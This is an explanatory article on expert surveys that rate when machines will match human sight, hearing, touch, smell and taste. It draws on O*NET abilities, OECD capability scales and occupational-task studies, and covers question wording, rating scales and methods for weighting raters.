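# Expert surveys on when AI will match the human senses: collecting, summarising and checking the ratings

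## The human senses and why experts are asked about machines

Researchers and governments ask specialists how well machines can see, hear, touch, smell and taste, and when machines will do so as well as people. This is called expert elicitation, which means collecting specialists' judgements by a set procedure so that they can be summarised and compared. Few surveys cover only the senses, and most of the evidence comes from single questions in larger surveys about jobs or about artificial intelligence (AI) as a whole.

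*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One task in the survey, which depends on hearing, was to transcribe what speakers with different accents say against background noise "as well as a typical human can". Half of the researchers were asked in how many years the chance of this being feasible would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A researcher who answered 5 years for 50% would be giving the task an even chance of being feasible within five years.

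That answer means one researcher saw an even chance that machines could match an ordinary listener at this task by late 2028. The survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to, so the 5 is not a forecast of what will be built or sold. It also doesn't measure how good machines were in 2023, since a researcher who thought they were nearly there and one who thought they were far behind but improving fast could both have written 5. The wording leaves some room for interpretation, as one respondent may picture a café and another a building site. The standard is a typical human, which is a lower bar than a court reporter. The answer also covers only one part of hearing, and doesn't show whether a machine can tell where a sound came from or pick up a very faint one.

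### The sensory abilities in O\*NET

Describing which parts of a sense a survey covers requires a list of those parts. Researchers on work and automation most often use the list from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes jobs partly by 52 human abilities. O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Abilities* sorts these into cognitive, physical, psychomotor and sensory abilities. There are twelve sensory abilities, seven for sight and five for hearing and speech.

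| Sensory ability | What a person with it can do |
|---|---|
| **Sight** | |
| Near vision | See details within a few feet |
| Far vision | See details at a distance |
| Visual colour discrimination | Match colours or tell them apart, including shades and brightness |
| Night vision | See in low light |
| Peripheral vision | See objects or movement to the side while looking ahead |
| Depth perception | Judge which of several objects is nearer, or how far away one is |
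| Glare sensitivity | See objects in glare or bright light |
| **Hearing and speech** | |
| Hearing sensitivity | Detect sounds and tell apart differences in pitch and loudness |
| Auditory attention | Focus on one sound among distracting ones |
| Sound localisation | Tell the direction a sound came from |
| Speech recognition | Identify and understand what another person says |
| Speech clarity | Speak so that others can understand |

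The list does not include touch, smell or taste. Touch is mentioned only as an example of a source of information in the definition of time sharing, a cognitive ability. Hand abilities, such as finger dexterity, are classed as psychomotor, and their definitions mention movement and grasping but not feeling. A survey that takes its questions from this list can therefore cover sight and hearing in some depth, but it cannot directly cover a cook's sense of taste or a doctor's sense of touch.

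The group also oddly includes speech clarity, which is something a person produces, so only eleven of the twelve abilities take in information. Several abilities that most people would connect with seeing and hearing are classed as cognitive instead. These include flexibility of closure, which is the ability to find a known pattern hidden in distracting material, and oral comprehension, which is very close to speech recognition. The transcription question from the survey of AI researchers combines two abilities on the list, speech recognition and auditory attention. Anyone comparing "the sensory abilities" between two surveys needs to check which abilities each survey included.

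### Sensor, perception and action

In a healthy person the eyes and brain work together, so a definition such as "see in low light" needs no further analysis for people, but it does for machines. A machine needs a sensor to pick up the signal, perception (the processing that works out what the signal represents), and often a way to act on the result. Engineers can improve any one of these without the others. An infrared camera can register a scene that looks black to a human eye, and in that narrow sense it has better night vision than any person. The software behind the camera may still mistake a fallen tree for a shadow, and a robot that recognises the tree may be unable to step over it.

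The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on economic and education policy, makes similar distinctions in its AI Capability Indicators. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each, and level 5 means that a machine reproduces the whole human ability. Vision is the only sense with its own scale. The OECD rates a system's vision mainly on how wide a range of objects and scenes it can interpret and how well it copes with changes in visual conditions. The scale is therefore mostly about perception. A more sensitive camera may help in poor light, but it does not widen the range of scenes that the system understands.

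The OECD covers touch in a separate scale for manipulation, the handling of objects. It distinguishes the physical movements, the perception that guides them (by tactile, visual or other sensors) and the planning that adjusts them. A robot can get a low level on this scale because its fingers are clumsy, because it cannot feel an object slipping, or because it plans badly, and the level alone does not show which of these is the cause.

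The same ambiguity affects forecasts. One task that Grace and colleagues listed is folding laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. A robot needs sight for that, and probably touch, but a researcher who forecasts a late date may be thinking of the robot's hands and motors. Other tasks in the survey are much closer to pure perception. One is to recognise an object, such as a platypus, in real-world scenes after seeing a single labelled picture of it, "to the extent that a typical human can". Another is to watch a short video of a scene and build a three-dimensional model good enough to show the scene realistically from a quite different angle. Even the platypus task requires learning from one example as well as seeing.

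Conversely, a test of another skill can become a test of the senses when a machine takes it, because people who design tests for humans take eyesight for granted. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*, an OECD study in which experts judged whether AI could pass tests written for adults, gives the example of counting the objects in a picture. This tests counting in people but object recognition in machines, so an expert who expects a machine to fail may have no doubts about its arithmetic.

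### Three kinds of judgement

Experts can judge how good machines are now, how good they will be at a given date, or when they will reach a given level. Reports on such surveys sometimes mix up these three judgments, although one cannot be used in place of another.

The OECD's expert group rated the AI systems that existed in November 2024, placing the best at level 3 out of 5 for vision and level 2 for manipulation. Vision systems at level 3 could handle modest changes in lighting and in an object's appearance, but not large ones. Part of the evidence was a sample of 120 computer vision applications, of which the OECD placed half at level 2, only three at level 4 and none at level 5. The rest was a set of judgements on 32 component capabilities of vision, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, based on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from the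 chatbot ChatGPT 4o. The vision rating therefore mixes expert opinion with other material. The OECD warned that many researchers might not agree with it, and it is now two years old, which is a long time in this field.

In a judgement about a given date, the expert says what machines will be able to do by then, such as which level of the vision scale they will have reached by 2035. In a judgement about arrival, the expert gives the year when machines will reach a specified ability, as in the transcription question. Grace and colleagues gave the other half of their respondents both the task and the timeframe, and asked for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

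Where tests exist, readers can check a judgement about the present against the results immediately, but they cannot check a forecast until its date arrives. They also cannot convert a level into a year, because the steps on the scale were not designed to take equal time. Knowing that machine vision was at level 3 in 2024 therefore does not show how long it will take to reach level 4.

Some published numbers look like judgements of machine ability but belong to none of the three kinds. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, used a language model to score how closely each of 16 robot capabilities relates to each of the 52 O\*NET abilities. The model was told to rate relatedness and to ignore whether present-day robots could perform at a human level. Summed over the 16 capabilities, depth perception scored 8.35 out of a possible 16, the third highest of the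 52 abilities, while sound localisation scored 1.52. Depth perception scored high because much of what robots do involves judging distance. The scores don't measure how well robots judge distance or locate sounds.

### Why ask experts at all

An alternative to asking experts is to measure what machines can do. AI researchers have many benchmarks, which are fixed tests for scoring machines and sometimes people. Benchmarks for recognising pictures and transcribing speech have existed for years. Where a good benchmark exists, an expert's opinion about machines' present ability adds little.

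But according to the OECD, benchmarks mostly cover areas of current research, so many skills that matter at work have no test. They also leave out tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for current systems, and the hard tasks are where one would look for human-level performance. For manipulation, the OECD found 11 benchmark tasks that reached the lower levels of its scale, and no benchmark that covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. A benchmark score also measures performance only at the time of the test. One can extend a trend in scores into the future, but an expert has to judge whether the trend will hold.

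The case for asking AI researchers is that they know the technology and have watched it develop. Grace and colleagues give this reason for their own survey, but caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, note that people who know a job well often know little about AI, and vice versa. They add that averaging many ratings removes individual errors, but not a gap in knowledge that all the raters share.

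Judging when AI will match human sight requires knowing how well both machines and people see. A computer-vision researcher knows what cameras and software can do, but may not know how well an ordinary person sees at dusk. Asking a hundred researchers with the same gap in their knowledge would not fill it. This is a reason to choose experts carefully, but their opinions are still worth collecting, since for touch, smell and taste there may be little other evidence.

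### Who uses the answers

Labour economists are the heaviest users of ability data. Of the 19 core studies of AI's effect on work that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used O\*NET. A common method is to score how machines relate to each ability, then use those scores to calculate one for each occupation. To do this, Sartor and colleagues use O\*NET's ratings of each ability's importance (1 to 5) and required level (0 to 7) in each occupation. They divide each rating by its maximum and multiply the results, so an ability with importance 4 and level 3.5 gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average of the ability scores is the occupation's exposure to robotics, which they then standardise across occupations. An error in the score for near vision therefore affects the result for every occupation that needs near vision.

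Gaps in the list of abilities also affect the results calculated from it. When Sartor and colleagues removed their 16 robot capabilities from the calculation one at a time, removing tactile and force sensing made the least difference, moving occupations by an average of 0.4 percentile points, compared with 1.2 for visual perception. A small effect would be expected because none of the 52 abilities covers touch, which leaves few abilities to relate to a robot's sense of touch. The result therefore isn't good evidence that touch matters little for the automation of work.

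Education planners want to know which skills will still be worth teaching. The OECD study of adult tests was meant to help answer that question, and the capability scales come from the same project. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) maps all nine scales to occupations to assess how AI may affect work, skills and education over the next five to ten years. Vision matters to this assessment because some occupations are more exposed to robotics and machine vision than to systems that work with language. Technology agencies need to decide what research to support, and some run Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses.

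Finally, AI forecasters use perception tasks as milestones, which are specific tasks for which one can date a machine's first success. They are usually interested in AI as a whole, and their best-known results are about that. In aggregate, the researchers in the 2023 survey gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047. Since "every possible task" includes those that need good sight or hearing, this forecast gives at most a latest date for them, and the researchers gave much earlier dates when asked about single perception tasks.

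## Choosing the experts and wording the question

Before running a survey about machine senses, organisers have to decide whom to ask, what to ask about and what counts as matching a person. Each decision can change the result even if the machines stay the same.

### Who counts as an expert

Large surveys of AI researchers, such as the one by Grace and colleagues, go to people who have published on machine learning. At least four other groups also know something relevant, but all five have gaps in their knowledge.

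| Expert | Can judge | Often cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning author | What current software can recognise, and how fast it is improving | How well people see or hear, or what a sensor costs |
| Roboticist | Whether perception is good enough to guide a moving machine | Fields that involve no robots, such as transcription |
| Sensor engineer | How faint a light, sound or smell a device can register, and at what price | Whether software can work out what the signal means |
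| Perception psychologist | How well people see, hear or feel, and how much they differ | What the newest machines can do |
| Someone who does the job | Which details matter at work, and what a mistake costs | Machines that have not reached the workplace |

AI researchers also know some parts of their field better than others. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed expert elicitation methods for the OECD's AI and the Future of Skills project, note that a specialist in language software may not know about recent advances in machine vision. Such a person may rate machines too low on any question that includes a picture. Nobody can keep up with the thousands of AI tests, so even a well-read expert judges from the results they know.

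Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization (HumRRO) in the United States, propose that the judgements come from teams of computer scientists who know AI and robotics, psychologists who study work, and people who hold the jobs in question. A survey on the senses would also need a perception psychologist on the team, because a psychologist who analyses jobs can say that a welder needs good near vision but doesn't usually measure how good a typical welder's near vision is.

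### Getting experts to answer

In 2022 the OECD project team tested how many computer scientists it could recruit to rate whether AI could answer science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. Baret and colleagues report that the team e-mailed 170 experienced researchers, 119 of them recommended by experts already working with the project. Only 44 answered the first e-mail, and 18 (11% of those contacted) completed the survey. The team also advertised to graduate students, and 15 of the 19 who showed interest completed the survey, so students made up nearly half of the final group of 33.

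Baret and colleagues give a final response rate of 52% because they count only people who had answered the first e-mail. Both 52% and 11% are correct, but 11% is the better guide to how well the experienced respondents represent the researchers the team approached. Comparing response rates between surveys requires checking what each one is a percentage of.

The team also tested incentives by randomly dividing the 44 interested researchers into four groups of 11. More than half of those offered €800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a future report. The group offered both had the highest completion rate. Respondents rated interest in the assessment as their main reason for taking part. The completion rates suggest that payment mattered more than those ratings imply, although in a group of 11, one person changes the rate by 9 percentage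 points.

A low response rate distorts a result only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently. Most of those who dropped out told the team that they lacked time or interest, which is little evidence of their views on AI. Secrecy is a more worrying reason. Baret and colleagues found that industry researchers often felt uncomfortable taking part because they had to protect business secrets. Companies develop many of the cameras, microphones and touch sensors that a survey on machine senses would cover, so the people who don't respond may be the ones who have seen the newest results.

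Recruiting experts by recommendation carries a different risk, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. Researchers whom core experts recommended answered the first e-mail somewhat more often than those the team found itself (29% against 20%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Reply rates also don't show whether the two groups held the same opinions.

Baret and colleagues conclude from the research literature and their own trials that small groups give similar overall results to large ones. They recommend large groups for simple questions that each expert can answer alone, and small groups that talk to each other for complicated questions. Their trials used tests of reading, arithmetic and science, and practical work tasks. Smell and touch have fewer specialists, so a group of 12 might include only one specialist, and the average would then mostly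 reflect the guesses of the other 11 members.

Organisers can give the specialist's answer more weight. In the "classical method" of elicitation, they test each expert and then give more weight to the judgements of those who performed better. Baret and colleagues warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that experts may resent the test. The OECD team used equal weights and let the experts exchange information in a meeting.

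### An ability, a task or a test item

A survey question on hearing could be about an ability, such as locating sounds, or about a work task that depends on it, such as finding the source of a rattle in a car. It could also use an item from an exam that mechanics take.

Dorsey and Oppler describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and generalisability. An exam item is concrete and close to the real job, but its rating applies to only one occupation. An ability applies to every occupation that needs it, but experts may picture it differently. Exam items also require far more judgements. O\*NET covers nearly 1,000 occupations, and a typical certification exam has about 160 questions, so rating every exam would take some 160,000 judgements. Dorsey and Oppler suggest choosing one occupation to represent each of 16 broad groups, which cuts the number to 2,560. At a minute each, these would still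 take one expert about 43 hours, compared with less than an hour for all 52 O\*NET abilities.

Exam items can also fail to test the senses they seem to be about. One sample question in Dorsey and Oppler asks what causes a flapping sound near the front of an engine, and offers four answers about loose and tight belts. Because the question describes the sound in words, a machine can answer it from a repair manual without ever having processed a sound. An expert who correctly says that AI can answer it is therefore not rating machine hearing.

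Dorsey and Oppler propose collecting judgements at several levels of detail and comparing them. If ratings of general abilities lead to the same conclusions as ratings of specific tasks, organisers can use the general ones and save much work. If not, they have to keep asking about each occupation. Agreement would not show that the ratings are right. Dorsey and Oppler say that showing this requires comparing the ratings with what AI systems actually do.

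### The OECD's studies of occupational tasks

The OECD tried out work tasks in two exploratory studies, in July and September 2022. It chose 13 tasks from six occupations, drawing on nine German and US tests. Staneva explains that the tests come from licensing and certification exams. In these exams, a product designer may have to design a container lid, and a cosmetologist may have to give a manicure. Some tasks depended mostly on language and reasoning, and others on sight, touch and manual skill.

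The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports the results of an online survey that 12 computer scientists had a week in July to answer. For each task, they rated their confidence that AI could carry it out as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know". They also marked which steps of the task AI could do independently, and most explained their answers. The instructions told them to consider techniques that researchers had already described, to allow for reasonable preparation and to judge only the final product, so AI did not have to work the way a person would. A week later, they discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting.

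The experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. For four of the 13 tasks, at least seven of the 12 experts leaned towards thinking AI could do the task. For five others, at least seven leaned towards thinking it could not yet do so. The remaining four tasks had no such majority. Written questions for dental medical assistants scored high, while tasks that needed precise handwork or advanced reasoning scored low. These ratings predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about AI today, but the problems with the questions would arise in any year.

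One problem was the length of the task descriptions. Experts were on average 35% confident that AI could give a manicure, which the survey described briefly, and 19% confident that it could do a chemical wave (a perm), which the survey described at length. Most of the other tasks with short descriptions also scored higher than those with long ones. The OECD suggests that short descriptions may leave out the hard parts of a task, or that the tasks with short descriptions may have been easier. A manicure, for instance, doesn't involve working on someone's head. To separate the two explanations, organisers would have to give some experts a short description of a task and others a long one.

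The experts' backgrounds may also have affected their ratings. The four who specialised in robotics were more confident on average than the other eight, especially about physical work in metal technology and product design. The OECD treats this difference with caution because the groups were so small. One of the four roboticists was the most confident of all 12 experts, with an average of 73%, and one person can greatly change the average of a group of four. Both groups gave physical steps lower ratings than steps that involved language and reasoning, and both doubted that AI could do nursing tasks.

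Giving a manicure takes sight, touch and steady hands, so its average rating of 35% in July doesn't show which of these the experts doubted.

For the September study, the OECD dropped four tasks, which were either written questions or had very short descriptions, and added videos and a revised analysis of the remaining nine. For each task, it selected the few capabilities that seemed most relevant from a list of 18 by the consultancy McKinsey. Experts then rated AI's current level in each capability and the level the task requires of a person, on a scale from 1 to 3.

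One of the 18 capabilities, sensory perception, covered all the senses together. Level 1 meant inferring simple things such as the presence of an object, the state of a light or the temperature. Level 2 added fine detail, video and some combining of information, and level 3 was "high human-like perception". A system with excellent eyesight and no sense of touch has no clear place on this scale, so two experts who agreed entirely about the technology could have given it different levels. The three level 1 examples also appeared under level 1 of "social and emotional sensing", where they make no sense and look like a copying error.

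For each expert, the OECD calculated the share of a task's capabilities in which the expert thought AI met or exceeded the human requirement, and then averaged the shares. If an expert thinks that AI meets the requirements of a nursing task in language, navigation and planning, but not in sensory perception, the score is three out of four, or 75%, even though a machine that cannot feel how firmly it is holding a patient cannot do the task. The OECD acknowledges this weakness.

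The experts doubted that AI met the job requirements in any of the broad capabilities. The gap was particularly wide for the nursing task, and comments on it from July had mentioned the depth of sensory perception it needs. Experts also saw more difficulty with sensory perception and dexterity in one metalworking task than in a simpler one. The ranking of tasks only partly matched the July ranking, which is not surprising because the July figure is a level of confidence in the whole task and the September figure is a share of capabilities.

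The group discussions were more informative than the scores. After both rounds, experts said that they had filled gaps in the questions with their own assumptions:

- Some imagined a general-purpose system and others a machine built for the task. The specialised machine might do the job better but cost more than a human worker.
- A robot that copes with a factory may fail in a home, and the tasks did not always say where the work took place. Small details mattered too, such as the type of hair in the chemical wave.
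- The questions did not separate the software from the robot's body. Experts pointed out that the hardware is often what holds a robot back.
- In September, nobody was sure what "human-level" meant, since the scale also mentioned quartiles that did not fit it. "Better" than a human could refer to accuracy, speed or something else.
- Some experts did not know whether to rate AI's sensory perception in general or only the perception needed for the task in front of them.
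- It was unclear whether the robot would work alone or assist a person.

Many experts answered "Don't know" to the question about AI's current level because of such ambiguities. They asked for clearer thresholds, more examples and at least five levels, and advised against using the word "human" in the labels. The OECD decided to look for other uses for the occupational tasks and to explore O\*NET's scales, which illustrate levels of ability with specific activities.

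### Stating the threshold and the conditions

Several of the experts' complaints concern the threshold, the human performance that a machine must reach. Grace and colleagues used a typical human for some tasks and a median employee for another, and this choice can change the answer. A machine that detects an out-of-tune note better than most people but worse than a piano tuner has matched human hearing only if the threshold is a typical person. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), even its newer capability scales are inconsistent, with some comparing AI with average people and others with experts.

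The time and money that a question allows for development also matter. For its earliest ratings, in 2016, the OECD project asked what AI could do if a team had one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques. Baret and colleagues report that when the project reused this wording in 2021, some experts objected that $1 million was unrealistic for commercial AI development. For the occupational tasks, the project allowed any amount of effort. This avoids disagreement about the budget, but experts can then truthfully answer "yes" even if the machine would be too expensive to build in practice.

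The item "Machines will hear as well as people" has nearly all of these faults. A speech researcher might take it to mean transcribing conversations, and an engineer of rescue robots might take it to mean finding where a shout came from, so they would be answering different questions. An item that names one ability avoids this problem, such as "Machines will tell which direction a sound came from as well as people."

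In the statement "Machines will tell which direction a sound came from as well as people do", "people" could mean everyone, including those with hearing loss, or someone with unusual skill, such as a blind person who finds their way by sound. "As well as" could refer to accuracy or speed. A better version is: "Machines will tell which direction a sound came from with an error, in degrees, no larger than that of a typical adult with normal hearing."

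The engineer may now picture a street with traffic and echoes, and the researcher a quiet laboratory. They may also picture different machines. A wall of a hundred microphones has an advantage over two ears, and a system with a camera can cheat by looking for an open mouth. Someone could also tune the machine to one particular street. Finally, "will" has no date, and it is unclear whether a prototype counts. With all of this settled, the item becomes:

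> By the end of 2030, a device will have passed the following test. On a busy street that its makers have never used for tuning, loudspeakers five metres away play single words from random directions, as loud as a raised voice. After each word the device has three seconds to say which direction it came from. It uses sound alone, is no larger than a human head and costs less than $1,000 to build. It passes if its average error in degrees is no larger than that of the middle-ranked person among 100 adults, aged 18 to 40 and with normal hearing, who take the same test with their heads still.

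A careful organiser would also replace "busy" with a noise level and "normal hearing" with the result of a hearing test. If the two experts still disagree, they probably disagree about the technology. The $1,000 limit is arbitrary. The organiser could ask the question both with and without it to see how much of the difficulty comes from the price.

The item is now precise, but it covers only one voice on one street. A device could pass and still miss a faint sound or fail to follow one speaker in a crowd. Covering all of hearing would take several such items, and covering all the senses would take dozens. Baret and colleagues found that experts will read only a limited amount of preparatory material when the survey is already long. Organisers therefore have to choose between a few precise items that leave out much of a sense and broad ones that experts interpret in different ways.

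### Alternatives to expert ratings

After six years of trials, Baret and colleagues concluded that expert ratings are a limited measure of AI. Experts usually reached broad agreement in discussion, but their numerical ratings still varied considerably, even after several rounds of improved instructions. Repeating the exercise every few years would also be expensive. The project therefore turned to direct measures, such as benchmarks and competitions, which the experts had already been citing to justify their answers. Experts now mainly select and interpret these measures, and give their own ratings where none exist.

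The OECD's capability scales follow this approach. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built them, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The change should help with vision, which has decades of benchmarks, but much less with smell and taste. The OECD also planned to launch a monthly expert survey in 2026 on abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. It would follow the model of a University of Chicago panel of economists, whose members respond to short statements, and would require much less work from each expert than the occupational studies did.

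Putka and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their June 2026 review for O\*NET. Their main objection is that too few people know both a job and AI. Although two of the three work for HumRRO, as Dorsey and Oppler do, Putka and colleagues are less hopeful about mixing different kinds of expert. They write that a mixture helps, but that each rater still judges from a partial understanding. This objection is most convincing for surveys that average the answers of experts working alone. It is weaker when experts talk to each other, since the OECD's experts shared references and reconsidered their views when they met. Putka and colleagues also object that people cannot keep ratings up to date for more than 800 occupations.

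Putka and colleagues propose that language models do the rating instead, because a model can draw on knowledge of both the job and AI. Several models would each rate every item several times, using a precise definition and a description of the job. The average would be the rating, and the spread between models would indicate how uncertain it is. They would then check the results against earlier studies and, in some cases, against independent ratings by experts.

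This would be much cheaper, and updating it would mostly mean running the same prompts again. But different language models learn from much the same text, so they may share gaps, as a group of experts does. The gaps are likely to be largest for touch, smell and taste, because people have written less about them than about language or vision. The proposal's 16 indices also cover knowledge, skills, tasks, other behaviour at work and whole jobs, but none of O\*NET's 52 abilities. A researcher who wanted a rating for night vision or sound localisation would have to adapt the method, and would still need human experts or measured results to check the rating.

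## Rating scales for human abilities

After choosing the experts and wording the question, organisers decide which answers to allow. Many surveys use Likert-scale ratings, in which experts choose from a set of ordered answers, usually four to seven, that the organisers code as numbers.

An expert may think that software can follow one speaker in a noisy room unless someone nearby has a similar voice. If the survey offers "not at all", "mostly not", "mostly" and "completely", the expert will probably choose "mostly", which the organiser will record as a 3. Another expert may think that software copes with any voice, but only in small rooms, and may also choose "mostly". The two ratings are then identical, although the experts disagree about where the software fails. The step from 1 to 2 may also be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3, which matters if anyone averages the ratings.

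### Three kinds of scale

Most surveys of machine abilities use one of three designs. The table applies each to auditory attention, the ability to focus on one sound among others.

| Scale | Possible question and answers | What a high number means |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or likelihood | "Machines can follow one voice in a noisy room as well as a typical person." Strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5), or 0% to 100% | The expert is confident that machines reach the threshold |
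| Automatability | "Could today's technology automate listening to one voice in a noisy room?" Not at all (1) to completely (4) | Machines could take over most or all of the work |
| Described levels | Level 1: follows a familiar voice over steady noise. Level 5: follows any voice in any crowd that a person could cope with | Machines cope with harder conditions |

An agreement scale measures how strongly an expert believes a statement. If the statement is that machines match people at a task, an expert who is certain that machines are slightly worse should choose "strongly disagree", and so should one who is certain that they can barely do the task. The scale therefore can't show how far machines fall short. Likelihood scales have the same limit. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* reports that experts were on average 35% confident that AI could give a manicure, which doesn't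 mean that AI could do 35% of a manicure.

An automatability scale allows for partial success, but it measures how much human work a machine could replace. A rating of "mostly" automatable could mean that a machine handles nine phone calls out of ten alone, or that it transcribes every call and a person corrects the mistakes. Experts may also disagree about whether a task counts as automatable if the machine is unaffordable. Sartor and colleagues cite research by Svanberg and others which found that, at current costs, only a minority of the vision tasks exposed to AI would be worth automating. An expert who takes cost into account will give many of these tasks a lower rating than one who doesn't.

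Automatability also suits tasks better than abilities. A factory automates a task that uses near vision, such as inspecting bottles for cracks, rather than near vision itself. An expert rating near vision on this scale therefore has to imagine work that depends on it, and one expert may think of inspecting bottles while another thinks of embroidery.

Describing each level of a scale gives all experts the same reference points and lets later readers look up what a 3 meant. Scales with these descriptions take much more effort to write. A description that mentions several things at once is also hard to apply when a machine meets only some of them, as with the OECD's vision scale.

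Organisers should offer an "unsure" answer whichever design they choose. Without it, a language researcher who knows nothing about electronic noses may pick the middle of the scale, and that answer will be counted as a judgement that machines have a moderately good sense of smell.

### The OECD survey of skills and abilities

Lassebie and Quintini (2022), in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, asked experts from different fields of AI research how automatable about 100 skills and abilities were. Experts also helped to develop the questions. Lassebie and Quintini then used O\*NET's data on what each occupation requires to work out which jobs were most at risk.

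The survey found that technology could now replicate several high-level cognitive skills. Even so, Lassebie and Quintini concluded that the jobs at highest risk would not disappear completely, because only 18 to 27% of the skills and abilities those jobs require were highly automatable. Such a percentage depends on which answers researchers count as "highly automatable". On a four-answer scale, for instance, counting only "completely" gives a lower share than counting both "mostly" and "completely".

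The experts' overall message about jobs has little to do with the senses, but Lassebie (2023), in *Skill needs and policies in the age of artificial intelligence*, discusses two sensory problems while summarising the survey and other research. Improved machine vision had made robots much better at picking up and placing objects, but they still had great difficulty pushing with the right force and making any movement that relies on feeling an object's texture. These comments appear under finger dexterity, which O\*NET classes as a psychomotor ability, so a reader who looked only at the sensory abilities would miss the findings about touch.

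The other problem is darkness. Lassebie writes that robots find it hard to work in cramped, dark places such as the inside of an aircraft wing. People can use their other senses to picture such a space, but this would take too much computation for a robot, so human operators still controlled many of these machines remotely. This is too broad as a claim about all robots, because a laser scanner measures distances without outside light, and a robot that carries one can map a dark room. A single rating for "working in a cramped space" would combine three separate questions: whether the robot can map the space in the dark, whether its scanner fits inside, and whether it can act on the map.

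### Working backwards from tasks to abilities

Another approach is to have experts rate work tasks and then calculate how the ratings relate to the abilities that the work requires. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, surveyed 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields. Each expert saw five occupations, with the five most important tasks of each, and answered the question "Do you believe that technology exists today that could automate these tasks?" The possible answers were:

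- Not automatable today (1)
- Mostly not automatable today, with a human doing most of the task (2)
- Could be mostly automated today, with a human still needed (3)
- Completely automatable today (4)
- Unsure

The survey produced 4,599 ratings of tasks from 70 occupations, or about 13 per task. If 156 experts had rated 25 tasks each, they would have produced only 3,900 ratings, so some presumably rated more than one set. Duckworth and colleagues asked only about existing technology so that experts would not have to make forecasts.

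O\*NET groups its roughly 20,000 tasks into 2,067 work activities, such as cutting fabrics or routing mail. According to an earlier workshop version by Duckworth and colleagues, the rated tasks covered 314 of these activities. To estimate the other 1,753, they trained a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which predicts an activity's score from those of similar activities and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They measured similarity using 120 O\*NET ratings of the skills, knowledge and abilities the work requires, including sight and hearing.

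The predictions were only moderately accurate. In tests on activities that experts had rated, the model came within half a point of the experts' score 64.5% of the time. Giving every activity the average score came that close 57.5% of the time, because so many scores were near the middle. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that this shows how hard subjective ratings are to model.

Two examples from the workshop version mainly involve perception. Experts gave "locate suspicious objects or vehicles" the lowest possible score, 1, while the model predicted 2.52. They gave "count prison inmates or personnel" a 4, and the model predicted 2.32. Duckworth and colleagues note that it is hard to confirm which estimate is right when the two disagree. For counting inmates, the experts' answer is much more plausible. The model had data only on what kind of worker does the counting, and most of a prison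 officer's other work involves dealing with people, which the model had learned to rate as hard to automate.

The same weakness affects what the model can show about the senses. Duckworth and colleagues calculated how much an activity's predicted score changes, on average, when its O\*NET rating for one ability rises by one point. The results for sight that were among the 25 strongest in either direction were:

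| Ability | Change in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Depth perception | +0.08 |
| Visual colour discrimination | +0.06 |
| Far vision | +0.04 |
| Night vision | +0.04 |
| Glare sensitivity | −0.07 |

No hearing ability was among the strongest 25 in either direction. All these effects are small on a scale from 1 to 4, and they are not ratings of machine vision. No expert was asked how well machines cope with darkness or glare, so the effects don't show that machines handle darkness well and glare badly.

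The numbers more likely reflect the kinds of jobs that need each ability. The model assigns every task the requirements of its whole occupation, so a bus driver filling in a form counts as work that needs night vision. Many driving and outdoor jobs require both night vision and resistance to glare, which makes it difficult for a model to separate their effects. The method cannot produce any result for taste or smell because O\*NET has no ratings for them, even though chefs were among the 70 occupations.

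Some scores also reflect expert opinion less directly than they appear to. The workshop version gives the maximum score of 4 to examining the physical characteristics of gemstones or precious metals, which requires excellent eyesight. No expert had rated that activity, so the model inferred the score from other activities, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.86 on a scale with a range of only three points.

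### Giving some raters more weight

About 13 experts rated each task, and Duckworth and colleagues combined their answers into one score using Independent Bayesian Classifier Combination, which estimates how each rater tends to answer and adjusts for it. They decided against a simple average because the four possible answers are ordered categories, and an average treats them as points on a continuous scale. However, they then averaged the task scores to get a score for each activity, so the same problem arises at that step.

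Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019), in *Towards better healthcare*, used the same method with 150 healthcare practitioners, who gave 2,608 ratings of how automatable the activities of their own professions were. They chose from the same four answers as in the survey of technical experts.

To see how the weighing works, imagine three nurses who rate whether technology could analyse medical images. Two answer "mostly" (3) and one answers "mostly not" (2), so a simple average gives 2.67. To keep the example short, assume that the right answer must be 2 or 3 and that both are equally likely at the start. The method looks at how the nurses answered about other activities:

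- The two nurses who answered 3 choose that answer often. They give it 60% of the time when 3 is right, and 50% of the time when 2 is right.
- The third nurse is more discriminating, and answers 2 in 80% of cases when 2 is right but in only 10% when 3 is right.

If the right answer is 2, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If it is 3, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036. The probability that 2 is right is therefore 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.036), or about 85%. The third nurse's answer outweighs the other two because those two are about equally likely whether the right answer is 2 or 3.

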